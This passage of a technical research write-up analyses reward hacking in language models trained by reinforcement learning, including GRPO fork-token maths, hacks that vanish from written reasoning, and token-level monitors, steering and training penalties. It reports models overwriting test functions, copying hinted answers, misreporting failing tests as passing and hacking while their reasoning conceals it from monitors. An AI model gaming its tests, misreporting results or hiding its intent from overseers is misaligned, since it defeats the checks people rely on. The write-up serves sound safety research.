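The near-chance result does not show this. For a given prompt, the activations at the last prompt token are the same in every rollout because the model has not sampled anything yet, so a probe there can only detect differences between prompts in h₀, the initial chance of a hack. If h₀ were 0.95 for every prompt, a hack would be nearly certain before the model wrote anything, yet the probe would still score at chance. This is a realistic possibility here, since the hack rate approached 100% during training.

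The near-perfect result is no better evidence of a decision. The hacked response was only a few tokens long, so its first tokens already contained the copied answer. Comparing the response with the number in the prompt identified every hack without using the activations. Even a classifier that used only the size of the answer had an AUC of 0.98, because ignoring the minus signs gives a larger total. The probe may have learned nothing about the model's choice beyond what was already in the text.

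Beigi and colleagues had more success reading activations just before a model's answer. In their coding models, probes could detect the three precursors of hacking before the hack rate began its sustained rise in training. One precursor was whether the model could explain how to exploit the tests. But the probes also worked on examples where the model did not hack, so they may detect that a model knows how to hack. That would help identify a risky model, but not the token where it chooses to hack.

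Changing activations gives better evidence about causes than reading them does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that swapping prompt activations between models could transfer reward hacking from one to another, or reduce it. Steering prompt activations also gave a better combination of low hacking and high accuracy than steering response activations. How a model represents the task before it writes anything can therefore affect whether it hacks.

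This does not rule out a fork later in the response. If the prompt's activations raise h₀ from 0.05 to 0.5, a hack becomes ten times as likely, but whether a particular rollout ends in one still depends on the tokens that follow.

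## How a fork can close or disappear from view during training

Training changes h₀, the probability that a response will end in a hack, measured before the model writes any of it. If training pushes h₀ close to 1, little that the model writes can raise it further. A token that decided the outcome earlier in training may now be nearly certain, and a researcher who examines only the finished model will find no fork there. Training can also change the written reasoning. A model may hack in almost every rollout without mentioning it, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will then find nothing to flag.

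### A hack that depends on one token

Suppose a model can't solve the median problem honestly, and a single token determines whether it overwrites `run_tests()`. With probability p, it writes the token that leads to the overwrite, and it then always earns the full reward. Otherwise it fails.

If k of the 16 rollouts in a GRPO group hack and the rest fail, each hack has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k) and each failure has −√(k/(16 − k)). Reinforcing the hacks and discouraging the failures both raise the log-odds of the hacking token, ln(p/(1 − p)). Averaged over the group, the direct push on the log-odds is

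√(k(16 − k)) / 16

The push is 0.24 when one rollout hacks, 0.5 when eight do, and zero when none or all of them do. Averaging over the groups that the model could produce at each value of p gives these figures:

| Chance of a hack (p) | Groups with both hacks and failures | Token entropy | Average push towards the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.008 nats | 0.004 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.056 nats | 0.037 |
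| 10% | 81% | 0.325 nats | 0.26 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.693 nats | 0.48 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.325 nats | 0.26 |
| 99% | 15% | 0.056 nats | 0.037 |

The same token determines the outcome in every row, so the concentration share is always 100%. The token's entropy exceeds the 0.672-nat threshold for forking tokens only while p is between about 40% and 60%, so a search for uncertain tokens would miss it at the start of training, when the hack is rare, and at the end, when it is routine.

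The middle stage is also short. If each training step moves the log-odds in proportion to the average push, p takes more than 20 times as many steps to rise from 0.1% to 10% as it does to rise from 10% to 90%. Of the steps p takes to rise from 0.1% to 99%, only about 4% occur while p is between 10% and 90%, and less than 1% while it is between 40% and 60%. Real optimisers rescale their steps, and every problem shares the same weights, so these numbers won't hold exactly in practice. But a hack that starts out rare should still stay rare for a long time and then rise suddenly.

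Honest solutions can delay a rare hack even longer. The expected change in an option's raw score is proportional to its probability multiplied by its advantage. If an honest solution and a hack earn the same reward, they have the same advantage, so the more common one gains more. A hack therefore grows fastest on problems where the model almost never succeeds honestly. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that fewer runs ended in hacking when the problems were easier.

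### How quickly real models learned to hack

Before training, the Qwen3-4B model that Wong and colleagues studied hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses. If the model chose whether to hack at a single token, the entropy there would be about 0.007 nats, as low as at positions where a model is almost certain of the next token.

Each training step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems. At the starting rate, the model would attempt the hack about once every four steps, or about 18 times in the first 80 steps. That was enough for the model to discover the loophole and begin to hack within about 80 to 100 steps.

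By the end of training, the model hacked in about 79% of its responses to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still wrote its own `run_tests()`. In total, it tried to replace the test function about 93% of the time. If a single token decided whether it did so, the entropy at that token would be 0.25 nats.

The 14% also affects which part of the response decides the outcome. A response counts as a hack only if the model's method is wrong, so the outcome depends on whether the method is correct as well as on whether the model replaces the test function. Suppose that every problem is equally hard and that the model is equally likely to replace the function whether or not its method is correct. Before training, the choice to replace the function would then account for nearly all of the variation in whether a response is a hack. At the end of training, the fork is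 still there, but the model almost always replaces the function, so that choice would account for only about a third of the variation. The rest would depend on whether the model had already written a correct method.

In some runs, correct solutions that also included a fake test function became less common towards the end, and outright hacks replaced them. This was probably because the fake function already guaranteed the reward, so a correct method added nothing. A resampling study that started from such a late checkpoint would find little variation where the model chooses a method or where it writes the test function.

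The small arithmetic experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B shows how much learning a hack depends on its starting probability. At first, the model never gave the wrong total that the grader accepted, so training had no hacks to reinforce. The experimenter then printed that total in the prompt, added a worked example that copied it, and made the sums longer. The hack rate then rose from 0% to 100% in about five steps, while the rate of correct answers fell from 64% to 0%.

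The experimenter next tried to produce a better-disguised hack by rewarding only responses with at least four lines of working. The grader did not check whether the working was correct, so the model could have written plausible steps and then copied the wrong total. But the hack rate reached 6% once and then fell, while accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

The experimenter attributes the result to the model never sampling a disguised hack, but the brief rise to 6% suggests it may have sampled some. Competition from honest answers could also explain this. If 78% of rollouts succeed honestly and 6% succeed by hacking, each successful rollout has the same advantage, so honest answers receive 13 times as much reinforcement in total. In the version where the model did hack, longer sums made honest success rarer and the worked example made the hack more likely. A loophole can therefore remain in an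 environment for a whole training run without the model learning to use it.

These runs differ in model, task and settings, so their speeds are not directly comparable, but they all show that a hack can take over within a small part of training. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 50 steps could have one model that almost never hacks and another that almost always does, with no record of the stage when a single token could determine whether the model hacked.

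### Estimating the rate of a rare hack

Waiting for rare hacks to appear by chance takes many samples. EleutherAI tried to estimate their rate earlier by having a model continue reasoning borrowed from a donor that exploited the tests. The researchers repeated the experiment at checkpoints throughout training.

The borrowed words make exploits more common, so the researchers had to correct for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. They used importance sampling:

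estimated exploit rate = average of [E × p(prefix) / q(prefix)]

Here E is 1 if the completed response is an exploit and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the model being tested would write the prefix, and q is the probability that the donor would. Suppose the donor writes a prefix once in 100 attempts and the tested model would once in 100,000. Each exploit that follows this prefix then counts as 0.001 of an exploit.

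The researchers compared the estimates with the rates they found by sampling without any borrowed words:

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimate from borrowed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

The estimates were far too low while exploits were rare, and became reasonable only when exploits were common enough to count directly. An estimate can exceed 100% because a few responses with very large weights can dominate the average.

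The early estimates failed because the donor's openings were about exploiting the tests, while most early exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned such a plan. Any search that begins with text about cheating has this problem, since it may find how a model would hack deliberately but miss how it currently hacks.

Explicit mentions of an exploit also moved earlier in the reasoning. The first mention, if any, typically came 74% of the way through at checkpoint 15 and 41% of the way through at checkpoint 44. The size of the shift is uncertain because only about 21 exploits at checkpoint 15 contained a mention. If the shift is real, a monitor that learned to examine the last quarter of the reasoning at one checkpoint would start too late at a later one.

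The trend in the estimates was more useful than their values. Its slope over the first few checkpoints separated the types of exploit that would later pass a 10% rate from those that would not (AUC 1.00). Openings written by Claude gave an AUC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. But most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, and only two from the model that had. Predicting which hacks will emerge within a single reinforcement learning run would be much harder.

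### How a hack can leave the written reasoning

In EleutherAI's supervised fine-tuning experiment, the reasoning mentioned exploits more often as training went on. Reinforcement learning can make such mentions less frequent. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first noticed this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used open models to reproduce earlier work on reward hacking. Whether the reasoning mentioned the hack seemed to depend on the KL penalty.

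The team tested this further in June 2026. The models wrote code in an environment with three loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and included a request not to use them. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so hacking was almost the only way to earn the reward. They trained with and without a KL penalty and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning matched the code.

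Olmo-3-32b learned to hack with or without the penalty, but in all three pairs of runs its reasoning was less faithful with the penalty. Qwen-2.5-32b, trained once in each condition, hacked with unfaithful reasoning about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it.

The team's explanation starts from the way the penalty acts on each token. In expectation, it works like an extra reward of

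−β ln[p(token, model in training) / p(token, reference model)]

where β was 0.02. Suppose that the reasoning reaches a point where the model now has a 50% chance of writing a word that begins a plan to overwrite the tests, and the reference model would have written it 0.1% of the time. Writing that word costs 0.02 × ln 500, or about 0.12. A word that is as likely as it was before training costs nothing.

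The code that carries out the hack is also penalized, but the model can't earn the reward without it. If the model can write the same code without first describing the plan in its reasoning, it can drop the description, keep the reward and avoid the penalty for describing it. But if it needs that reasoning to work out the hack, dropping it would lose the reward, which is much larger than the penalty.

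This pressure could become more important as the fork closes. Once all 16 rollouts of a problem hack successfully, only the KL penalty still contributes to the update from them, unless the training code discards such groups. The penalty pulls both the code and the reasoning back towards the reference model. If this lowers the hack rate, failed rollouts reappear and the reward starts to reinforce the hack again. But if the penalty removes a sentence that explained the hack and wasn't needed for it, nothing similar brings that sentence back. The researchers did not test this sequence, but it follows from how GRPO computes advantages.

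When the reasoning was unfaithful, its tokens had drifted much less from the reference model than in a run that rewarded faithful reasoning. One possible remedy, applying the penalty only to the code, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Both results support the idea that the penalty suppresses descriptions of the hack, but the remaining unfaithful reasoning suggests that something else also contributes.

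The models had learned to write earnest reasoning about solving problems, and they may have kept doing so while the code they wrote changed. This could explain why Qwen's reasoning was usually unfaithful even without the penalty, but it doesn't explain why the penalty made such a difference for Olmo.

Another possibility is that the models memorised the hacks. The same three loopholes worked on every problem, so a model could learn to produce the code without rediscovering it each time. The AISI researchers reject memorisation as the main cause because Olmo's reasoning stayed faithful without the penalty. But memorisation may still allow the penalty to work, since a model can drop its reasoning without losing reward only if it no longer needs that reasoning.

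The model might also reason about the hack in its internal activations. The researchers expected such hidden reasoning to lead to more misbehaviour on other tasks than memorisation would. However, the models with faithful reasoning showed about three times as much misalignment in separate tests. This is some evidence against hidden reasoning, but only if the researchers were right about how it would generalise.

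### Hidden hacks without a KL penalty

Hacking can disappear from a model's reasoning even without a KL penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models without one. On one task, they rewarded responses that exceeded the prompt's word limit. On another, the model compared two answers of equal quality, and they rewarded it for preferring Gemini's answer over Claude's. On the third, they rewarded code that passed some tests but failed at least one.

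The models hacked in 87% of rollouts on average, compared with 5% for control models that received the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacking rollouts. On the word-limit task, some responses were three times too long even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code".

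Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mainly reason about what the prompt mentions while still learning to maximise the reward. This could reconcile their findings with the Olmo results, because the AISI prompts described the loopholes, while Yan and Hewitt's described only the intended task. It would also explain why a model trained without a KL penalty discussed the loopholes in the AISI experiments. If this explanation is right, faithful reasoning about a hack may depend on the prompt mentioning it, and a developer can't mention a loophole nobody has noticed.

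Reasoning that doesn't mention a hack may still help cause it. Yan and Hewitt gave reasoning from their hacking models to the original models, which had never trained on the misleading rewards, and let them write the response. On the word-limit task, reasoning that didn't mention the hack led to overlong responses about as often as reasoning that openly stated the rewarded goal. It listed so many topics to cover that a long response was likely to follow. A monitor checking each sentence could miss the problem, but resampling from before and after the list might still show that overlong responses became more likely.

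On coding, by contrast, the original model wrote faulty code 28 percentage points less often when given the hacking models' usual reasoning than when given reasoning that stated the rewarded goal. Much of the learned behaviour seems to have been in how the trained model wrote its code, regardless of the reasoning before it. A search for the decision in that reasoning could find nothing either because the deciding tokens are in the code or because training has left no uncertainty anywhere.

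Training can also remove reasoning that has no effect on the reward. In an early run of the arithmetic experiment, with an honest grader, the model started giving its answer before its explanation. The explanation could no longer help it find the answer, and accuracy fell from 31% to 16%. In one of the coding environments in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, a Qwen2.5-1.5B model learned a hack that skipped the reasoning entirely. The grader accepted any solution containing the keyword `else`, so the model didn't need to reason to get the reward.

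A hack is more likely to stay visible if the model has to reason to carry it out. The same study put the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, either directly or as a calculation (12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3). Qwen2.5-7B learned to use the calculations more slowly than the direct answers, although its reward eventually reached a similar level. A monitor caught the hacks that used calculations much more often, because the model had to do the calculation in its reasoning.

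Many coding hacks may not require that much work. The AISI team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini in environments with known exploits, and found they could almost always find an exploit without written reasoning. This shows that the models can hack this way, but not that they usually would. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, including their need to write out reasoning to solve hard problems.

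### Cutting the reasoning short

If a model no longer needs its reasoning to earn the reward, it should be able to earn it after writing only a small part of that reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* uses this idea in a test called TRACE:

1. Take a finished response and cut off its reasoning at several points, from near the beginning to the end.
2. At each point, end the reasoning there and make the model answer immediately. For mathematics problems, sample five answers.
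3. Record the share of answers that earn the reward.
4. Plot this share against how much of the reasoning the model kept. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.

A model that copies a hint can earn the reward almost immediately, so its curve is high from the start, while an honest model usually needs most of its reasoning, so its curve stays low until near the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the score rose sharply when the model began to hack, and stayed low in a model trained without the loophole. Reasoning length and overall KL divergence from the starting model changed similarly in both models, so neither measure could be used to detect the hack.

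Written reasoning can mislead readers about when a model decides to hack. One puzzle from the study asks how many carrots a horse can earn by moving around a chessboard, and the prompt begins with the hinted answer, 0. The model's reasoning works out a net gain of two carrots, checks that the route is possible, and then concludes that the answer is 0. Hacking models in this setting could often give the hinted answer near the start of the reasoning, and later changed any result that did not match it. The decision may therefore have come before the last sentence, where the written answer changes.

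The same happened with a grader that accepted any negative number as correct. Some models worked through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, these models were already giving negative answers at early points. The minus sign was therefore close to certain before the models wrote it, and its outcome shift would have been small, even though it looks like an ideal example of a hack decided at one token.

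This suggests that a search based on resampling may find a hack probability curve that is high and almost flat throughout the reasoning. If h₀ is 0.95, the expected squared shifts across all tokens sum to only 0.0475, compared with 0.25 when h₀ is 0.5. A researcher could resample every sentence of a hacking rollout and find no large jump.

TRACE can't establish by itself that the probability of hacking is high at the start of a response. A model stopped after ten words may copy the hint because it hasn't had time to solve the problem, even if it would have found an honest answer later. The hacking models' full responses also failed when the hint was wrong, so the starting probability was probably high. Resampling complete responses from the beginning would measure it directly.

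A model can also score high without hacking. It may keep reasoning about an easy problem long after it could have given the answer, or guess correctly on a multiple-choice question without the reasoning. TRACE uses the starting model's average score as its threshold for hacking, which works less well if that model already exploits some of the hints. Even so, TRACE detected far more hacks than a monitor that read the reasoning. In one comparison on code, its F1 score was about 0.6, while the monitor's stayed below 0.1.

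TRACE also has a run in which h₀ probably differed sharply between problems. About a quarter of the training problems contained a hint, and the model learned to hack when there was one. Its responses then split into two groups, hacks with high scores and honest answers with low scores. The prompt had largely determined whether the model would hack, so few problems would have had a fork to find.

The best place to look for a fork is therefore a checkpoint where the model hacks the same problem in some samples but not in others. When Wong and colleagues explained the evaluation function more fully in the prompt, one run reached a hack rate of only about 21%, so that run may contain such problems. The whole change took about five steps in the arithmetic experiment, so a developer studying a similar run would have to save the model at every step. Resampling the same problems at each checkpoint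 would show whether the fork closes where it first appeared or the decision moves earlier in the response as training continues.

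## Token-level monitors and steering

If training has taught a model to begin a hack at a few tokens, a developer could try to stop the hack at those tokens. A token-level monitor scores each token as the model writes it and raises an alarm when the scores get too high. Steering changes the model's activations to make the hack less likely.

### Turning token scores into an alarm

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, describe a monitor as a scorer plus a threshold. The scorer gives the token at position t a score sₜ, using only information available at that point. The first token to reach the threshold triggers the first alarm. A monitor can also combine scores before comparing them with the threshold, usually in one of three ways:

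- mean: (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- maximum: the largest sₜ
- maximum of rolling means: the largest average over any w consecutive tokens, a rule that *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced for probes

The maximum token score is better for detecting a hack decided at a few tokens, and the mean is better when the decision is spread over the whole rollout. Suppose a rollout has 80,000 tokens, about the average length in Meek and colleagues' coding transcripts, and honest scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If a hack raises the scores of five tokens by 6 points, the mean rises by only 0.0004, far less than its standard deviation of 0.0035. The hack is easy to detect from the maximum, because the highest score in an honest rollout is typically about 4.3. If the hack instead raises every token's score by 0.1, the maximum hardly changes,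 but the mean rises by 28 of its standard deviations.

A rolling window works best when it is as long as the signal. The five-token spike stands out by 13 standard deviations in a five-token window, but by less than one in a 1,000-token window. A developer who doesn't know how long the decision takes can run windows of several lengths at once. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, using short windows for isolated activations and long ones for repeated abuse.

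Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared such rules on requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of the requests sat inside very long prompts full of ordinary code:

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| One probe using maximum scores | 0% | 82.14% |
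| Maximum of ten-token rolling averages | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The researchers trained these probes and set their thresholds on shorter prompts. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, which gave the maximum many more chances to cross its threshold by accident. The probes also differed in other ways, so the aggregation rule may not explain the whole gap. Each harmful request took up only a small part of its prompt, which put the mean at a disadvantage, so the ranking could reverse for a hack that builds up over thousands of tokens.

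### False alarms in long rollouts

If each honest token has a probability q of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 tokens would flag about 55% of honest 80,000-token rollouts, but 0.3% of honest 300-token LeetCode solutions. To flag no more than 1% of the long rollouts, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in eight million tokens.

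Suppose a model hacks in 8% of long rollouts, the rate at which Gemini 4 Neon cheated in Gray Swan's tests, and the monitor catches 90% of those hacks. At a 55% false-alarm rate, only one in eight flagged rollouts would contain a hack.

In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, because the tokens share almost all of their context and a sentence about a trick may raise the score of every word in it. False alarms therefore tend to come in clusters. If they come in runs of ten, the same rate of one in 100,000 tokens produces an alarm in only about 8% of honest rollouts. But dependence also makes averaging less useful. Averaging ten scores cuts the variance to a tenth if they are independent, but only to 0.55 of its original value if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

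Rollouts without a hack can also score high at some point, as most did in *Breaking Bad*. A monitor could instead compare each score with earlier ones in the same rollout. In a typical cheating transcript, the "task badness" signal was higher by the time of the hack than in 95% of earlier turns.

The simplest way to account for dependence is to count flagged rollouts instead of flagged tokens. De Negri and colleagues choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than a set share of healthy responses in a validation set. They tested this on a different failure, in which models fall into repetitive loops. With a limit of 5%, their probes flagged between 4.5% and 5.6% of healthy responses to new prompts from the same sources.

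An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. A rule that flagged any response reaching the length limit identified looping responses with an AUC of at least 0.998, but it never fired before a loop began. The researchers therefore compare each monitor with alarms placed at random. On one model, Apertus, a simple probe's first alarm came before the loop in 66% of the looping responses it flagged, compared with 25% for random alarms. A monitor for reward hacking needs the same test of whether its first alarm comes before the hacking edit more often than a random alarm would.

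A second check can remove many of the remaining false alarms. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as the language model alone and had a lower weighted error, although the error bars were wide.

For the long coding rollouts, a second check that wrongly confirmed 2% of false alarms would reduce the share of honest rollouts flagged from 55% to about 1%. It would also miss some real hacks. If it confirmed 80% of the hacks the first monitor caught, the two together would catch 72% of all hacks. The second check should read the code as well as the reasoning, because a model can hack without mentioning it.

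### Why an entropy threshold cannot detect hacks

Raising an alarm whenever the model is uncertain would likely be a poor substitute for the probe. If coding agents are as uncertain as Qwen3-8B was on mathematics, the 0.672-nat entropy threshold for forking tokens would flag about 16,000 tokens in an 80,000-token rollout and still miss the `run_tests` fork.

Wilhelm and Kao found that models trained to hack can be less uncertain than honest ones. In their text-based game, Qwen's average entropy was 0.589 nats after training on ordinary examples and 0.465 after training on hacking examples. A rule that flagged high entropy would therefore have rated the ordinary version more suspicious.

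Flagging low entropy would not work either. A third version, trained on equal parts of the two kinds of example, also had an average entropy of 0.465 nats. It chose the game's easy grader in 22.5% of its steps, compared with 1.0% for the version trained only on hacking.

### Adding a vector and capping activations

Let hₜ be the model's activations at token t in one layer, and let v be a direction of length 1 that points towards hacking. The token's hack score is pₜ = v · hₜ. Meek and colleagues tested two ways to lower this score while Qwen3.5-27B was reasoning:

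- **Addition** applies the same change to every token: hₜ ← hₜ + s v. The new score is pₜ + s, so a negative s pushes away from hacking.
- **Activation capping** changes a token only if its score exceeds a threshold τ: hₜ ← hₜ − max(0, pₜ − τ) v. The new score is the smaller of pₜ and τ.

Suppose three tokens have scores of −12, −10 and 3. Adding −6 along the direction changes them to −18, −16 and −3, so the third token still scores well above the others. A cap at −8 leaves the first two unchanged and lowers the third to −8.

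Capping therefore combines a monitor with an intervention, because the score that would trigger an alarm also determines how much the activation changes. A false alarm matters less than it would if the monitor stopped the rollout, because capping only slightly changes the activation at a token just above the threshold.

The researchers also trained vectors directly. They took 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack and paired each with six honest alternatives, such as "I should not reward hack." They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a vector until it made the honest sentences more likely and the hacking ones less likely. They trained one version for addition and another for capping.

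### How much steering reduced hacking

Each method was tested on 30 impossible coding tasks and their original, solvable versions, with two attempts at each. The table shows selected results, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The first five interventions use the hack direction that Meek and colleagues built from labelled sentences.

| Intervention | Hacked the impossible task | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
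|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% (18–37%) | 60% (49–70%) | 75% (65–83%) |
| Cap at 0 | 10% (5–18%) | 67% (56–76%) | 75% (65–83%) |
| Cap at −8 | 3% (1–10%) | 72% (61–80%) | 77% (67–84%) |
| Cap at −12 | 0% (0–4%) | 75% (65–83%) | 72% (61–80%) |
| Add −2 | 3% (1–10%) | 80% (70–87%) | 72% (61–80%) |
| Add −6 | 0% (0–4%) | 78% (68–86%) | 77% (67–84%) |
| Trained vector, added at strength 16 | 0% (0–4%) | 92% (84–96%) | 82% (72–88%) |
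| Written specification in the prompt | 2% (0–7%) | 78% (68–86%) | 77% (67–84%) |

The fall in hacking is too large to be noise. Without steering, the model hacked in 16 of 60 attempts, and the most effective methods reduced this to two, one or none. These counts are too small to rank those methods. The higher solve rate with the trained vector is weak evidence of improvement, because it amounts to four more solved attempts out of 60 and tied for the best result among 21 interventions. The intervals may also be slightly too narrow, since two attempts at the same task are not fully independent.

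The written specification was a list of principles telling the model to produce only genuine solutions and to report impossible tests. It worked about as well as steering, but most of the benefit disappeared when an instruction in the user's message told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule preventing this did not apply. Meek and colleagues argue that steering would be more robust, but they did not test the steered models against the same instruction.

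Steering also worked on other tasks, though less completely. On 309 prompts asking for writing or code under an exploitable grading rule, subtracting the original hack direction reduced hacking from 42% to 28% (24–32%). A vector trained for these prompts reduced it to 6% (4–8%), but the share of empty, unfinished or repetitive answers rose from 4% to 11%. Steering needed a different strength on these prompts, so a setting that works on one kind of task may not work on another.

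### Why successful steering does not locate the decision

Capping acts on peaks in the hack score, but its success does not establish that the model decides to hack at those peaks. Adding a vector to every token worked at least as well, and both methods could succeed wherever the decision lies. Adding the vector everywhere changes the deciding token even if there is only one, and a low enough cap can change many tokens if hundreds each contribute a little.

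The results at different thresholds also give little support to the idea that only the highest peaks matter. The cap at 0 changed the fewest tokens and left a hack rate of 10%. Hacking disappeared only with caps at −12 and below, which affect more tokens. A cap below every score changes every token, much as addition does. Adding just −2 everywhere left as many hacks as the cap at −8.

Wilhelm and Kao tried steering only when a separate score passed a threshold. The results were uneven, and steering all the time produced the largest reductions in exploits. This could mean that the tendency to hack is spread over many tokens, or that the score didn't identify the right moments to steer.

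Steering could also reduce hacking by making the model finish sooner, without changing its decision at any particular token. Meek and colleagues note that steering away from their hack direction also pushes the model towards finishing the task. If an agent has a 1% chance of hacking at each action, stopping after 10 actions instead of 20 reduces its chance of hacking at least once from 18% to 10%.

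In *Breaking Bad*, steering had the opposite effect on persistence. Subtracting a moderate amount of the "task badness" direction reduced cheating from 97% to 39% on one impossible task, and when the model didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. Subtracting twice as much reduced cheating to zero, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed, so a hack rate of zero can mean that the model no longer recognises its failures. The model still solved the possible version of the task in all 20 attempts, so a test of coding ability would not have revealed the problem.

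A better test would steer only a few tokens, such as the 20 around the highest peak in each turn, and compare the results with steering 20 random tokens at the same strength in other rollouts. If steering at the peaks prevented most hacks and steering at random positions did not, the decision would probably depend on something near those peaks. The rollouts would also have to continue after the steering, in case the model returned to the hack a few sentences later.

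### Steering while the model is still learning

Meek and colleagues steered a model with frozen weights, but a model can adapt to steering during reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* tested this by training Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems where the models could overwrite the test function. The researchers built a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. While the models generated rollouts, the researchers removed any positive component along this direction, which is the same as capping the component at zero.

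The cap helped much less than caps did in Meek and colleagues' experiment. After 200 training steps, Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 72.3% with the cap and 99.9% without it, and Llama's was 53.4% with the cap and 78.9% without it. Phi-4-mini also solved more problems honestly with the cap, 6.1% instead of 1.2%, but far fewer than the 15.2% it solved after training without the loophole.

The researchers suggest that the models learned to hack without using the capped direction. That direction may also have been a poor match for hacking in code, or the cap may have been too high, since a cap at zero was the weakest in Meek and colleagues' results. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from training.

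Still, training will probably work against steering. Suppose steering divides the odds of writing `def run_tests` by 20, which reduces a 1% chance to about 0.05%. The model will discover the hack more slowly, but each success still earns the full reward and makes those tokens more likely. Training needs to raise their log-odds by only ln 20, or about 3, to cancel the steering. A cap can stop the score along one direction from rising further, but the reward still reinforces any other change in the weights that makes the hack more likely.

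## Penalising the decision during training

A penalty changes what training reinforces, whereas steering does not. If a model decides at one token to hack, that token is the natural one to penalise, but nearly every method researchers have tested acts on whole rollouts or something broader.

### Three responses to the same four hacks

Suppose none of the 16 rollouts in a GRPO group solves the median problem. Four overwrite `run_tests()` and receive a reward of 1. The other twelve end normally, fail the tests and receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token in the four hacks has an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the other twelve rollouts has an advantage of −0.58.

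A developer who knows which rollouts contain hacks could subtract 2 from their rewards, drop them before computing the advantages, or change the advantage to −1.73 only at the token that opens the fake test function. The last column of the table shows the average direct push on the log-odds of that token, assuming the model writes it 25% of the time.

| Response | Fork token in a hack | Rest of the hack | Honest failures | Push towards the hack |
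|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.43 |
| Penalise the rollout | −1.73 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −0.43 |
| Drop the rollout | no update | no update | 0 | 0 |
| Penalise only the fork | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.22 |

Penalising the whole rollout discourages hacking at the fork, but it also discourages any sound code in the hacks and reinforces every token of twelve wrong solutions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so subtracting 0.5 from each hack's reward would leave the advantages unchanged at +1.73 and −0.58. Subtracting 1 would make all the rewards equal and remove the signal, and subtracting more than 1 would reverse the signs of the advantages.

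Dropping the hacks before computing the advantages leaves twelve equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the developer drops the hacks afterwards, the failures keep their advantage of −0.58. This discourages the normal ending and still pushes the model towards the hack, at a quarter of the original strength.

The same leftover push explains why penalising only the fork has half the effect of penalising the rollout. To stop the hack from becoming more common, the fork's advantage has to fall below −0.58, the advantage of the normal ending, so setting it to zero would not be enough.

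The rest of the hack keeps its advantage of +1.73, including the `pass` that makes the fake function succeed and the wrong median method above it. The model therefore opens the fake function less often but becomes more likely to finish it once opened. It can also start the hack in other ways. Suppose the penalty eliminates the usual opening, but in 1% of rollouts the model defines `run_tests()` above its method instead. About 15% of groups will contain at least one such rollout. If that rollout is the only success in its group, it gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what each original hack received.

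A developer could avoid reinforcing the exploit code by penalising the fork and setting the advantage of the hack's other tokens to zero. The developer would still have to find the other openings.

### What a correctly located fork would gain

The main benefit of penalising only the fork is that the model would keep what it learns about coding. In the LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues, some responses solved the problem but still overwrote the test function. Penalising the whole response would discourage the correct method as well as the overwrite, while penalising only the fork would still reinforce the method.

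False alarms would also do less damage with a fork penalty. If a monitor wrongly flags an honest 300-token solution, a fork penalty discourages one token instead of the 300 that a rollout penalty would discourage.

These gains depend on finding the right token. If the developer penalises the choice between `merged` and `combined`, the model will change its variable names and continue to learn the hack. If the model is already likely to hack before it reaches `def run_tests`, a penalty there may only make it start the hack another way.

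### Penalising or dropping whole rollouts

Wong and colleagues compared penalising rollouts with dropping them, which they call screening, in *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier account of their LeetCode experiments with Qwen3-4B. They ran each setup three times, and without intervention the trained models hacked in about 79% of responses.

With a perfect monitor, the hack rate was about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers did not expect this and could not explain it.

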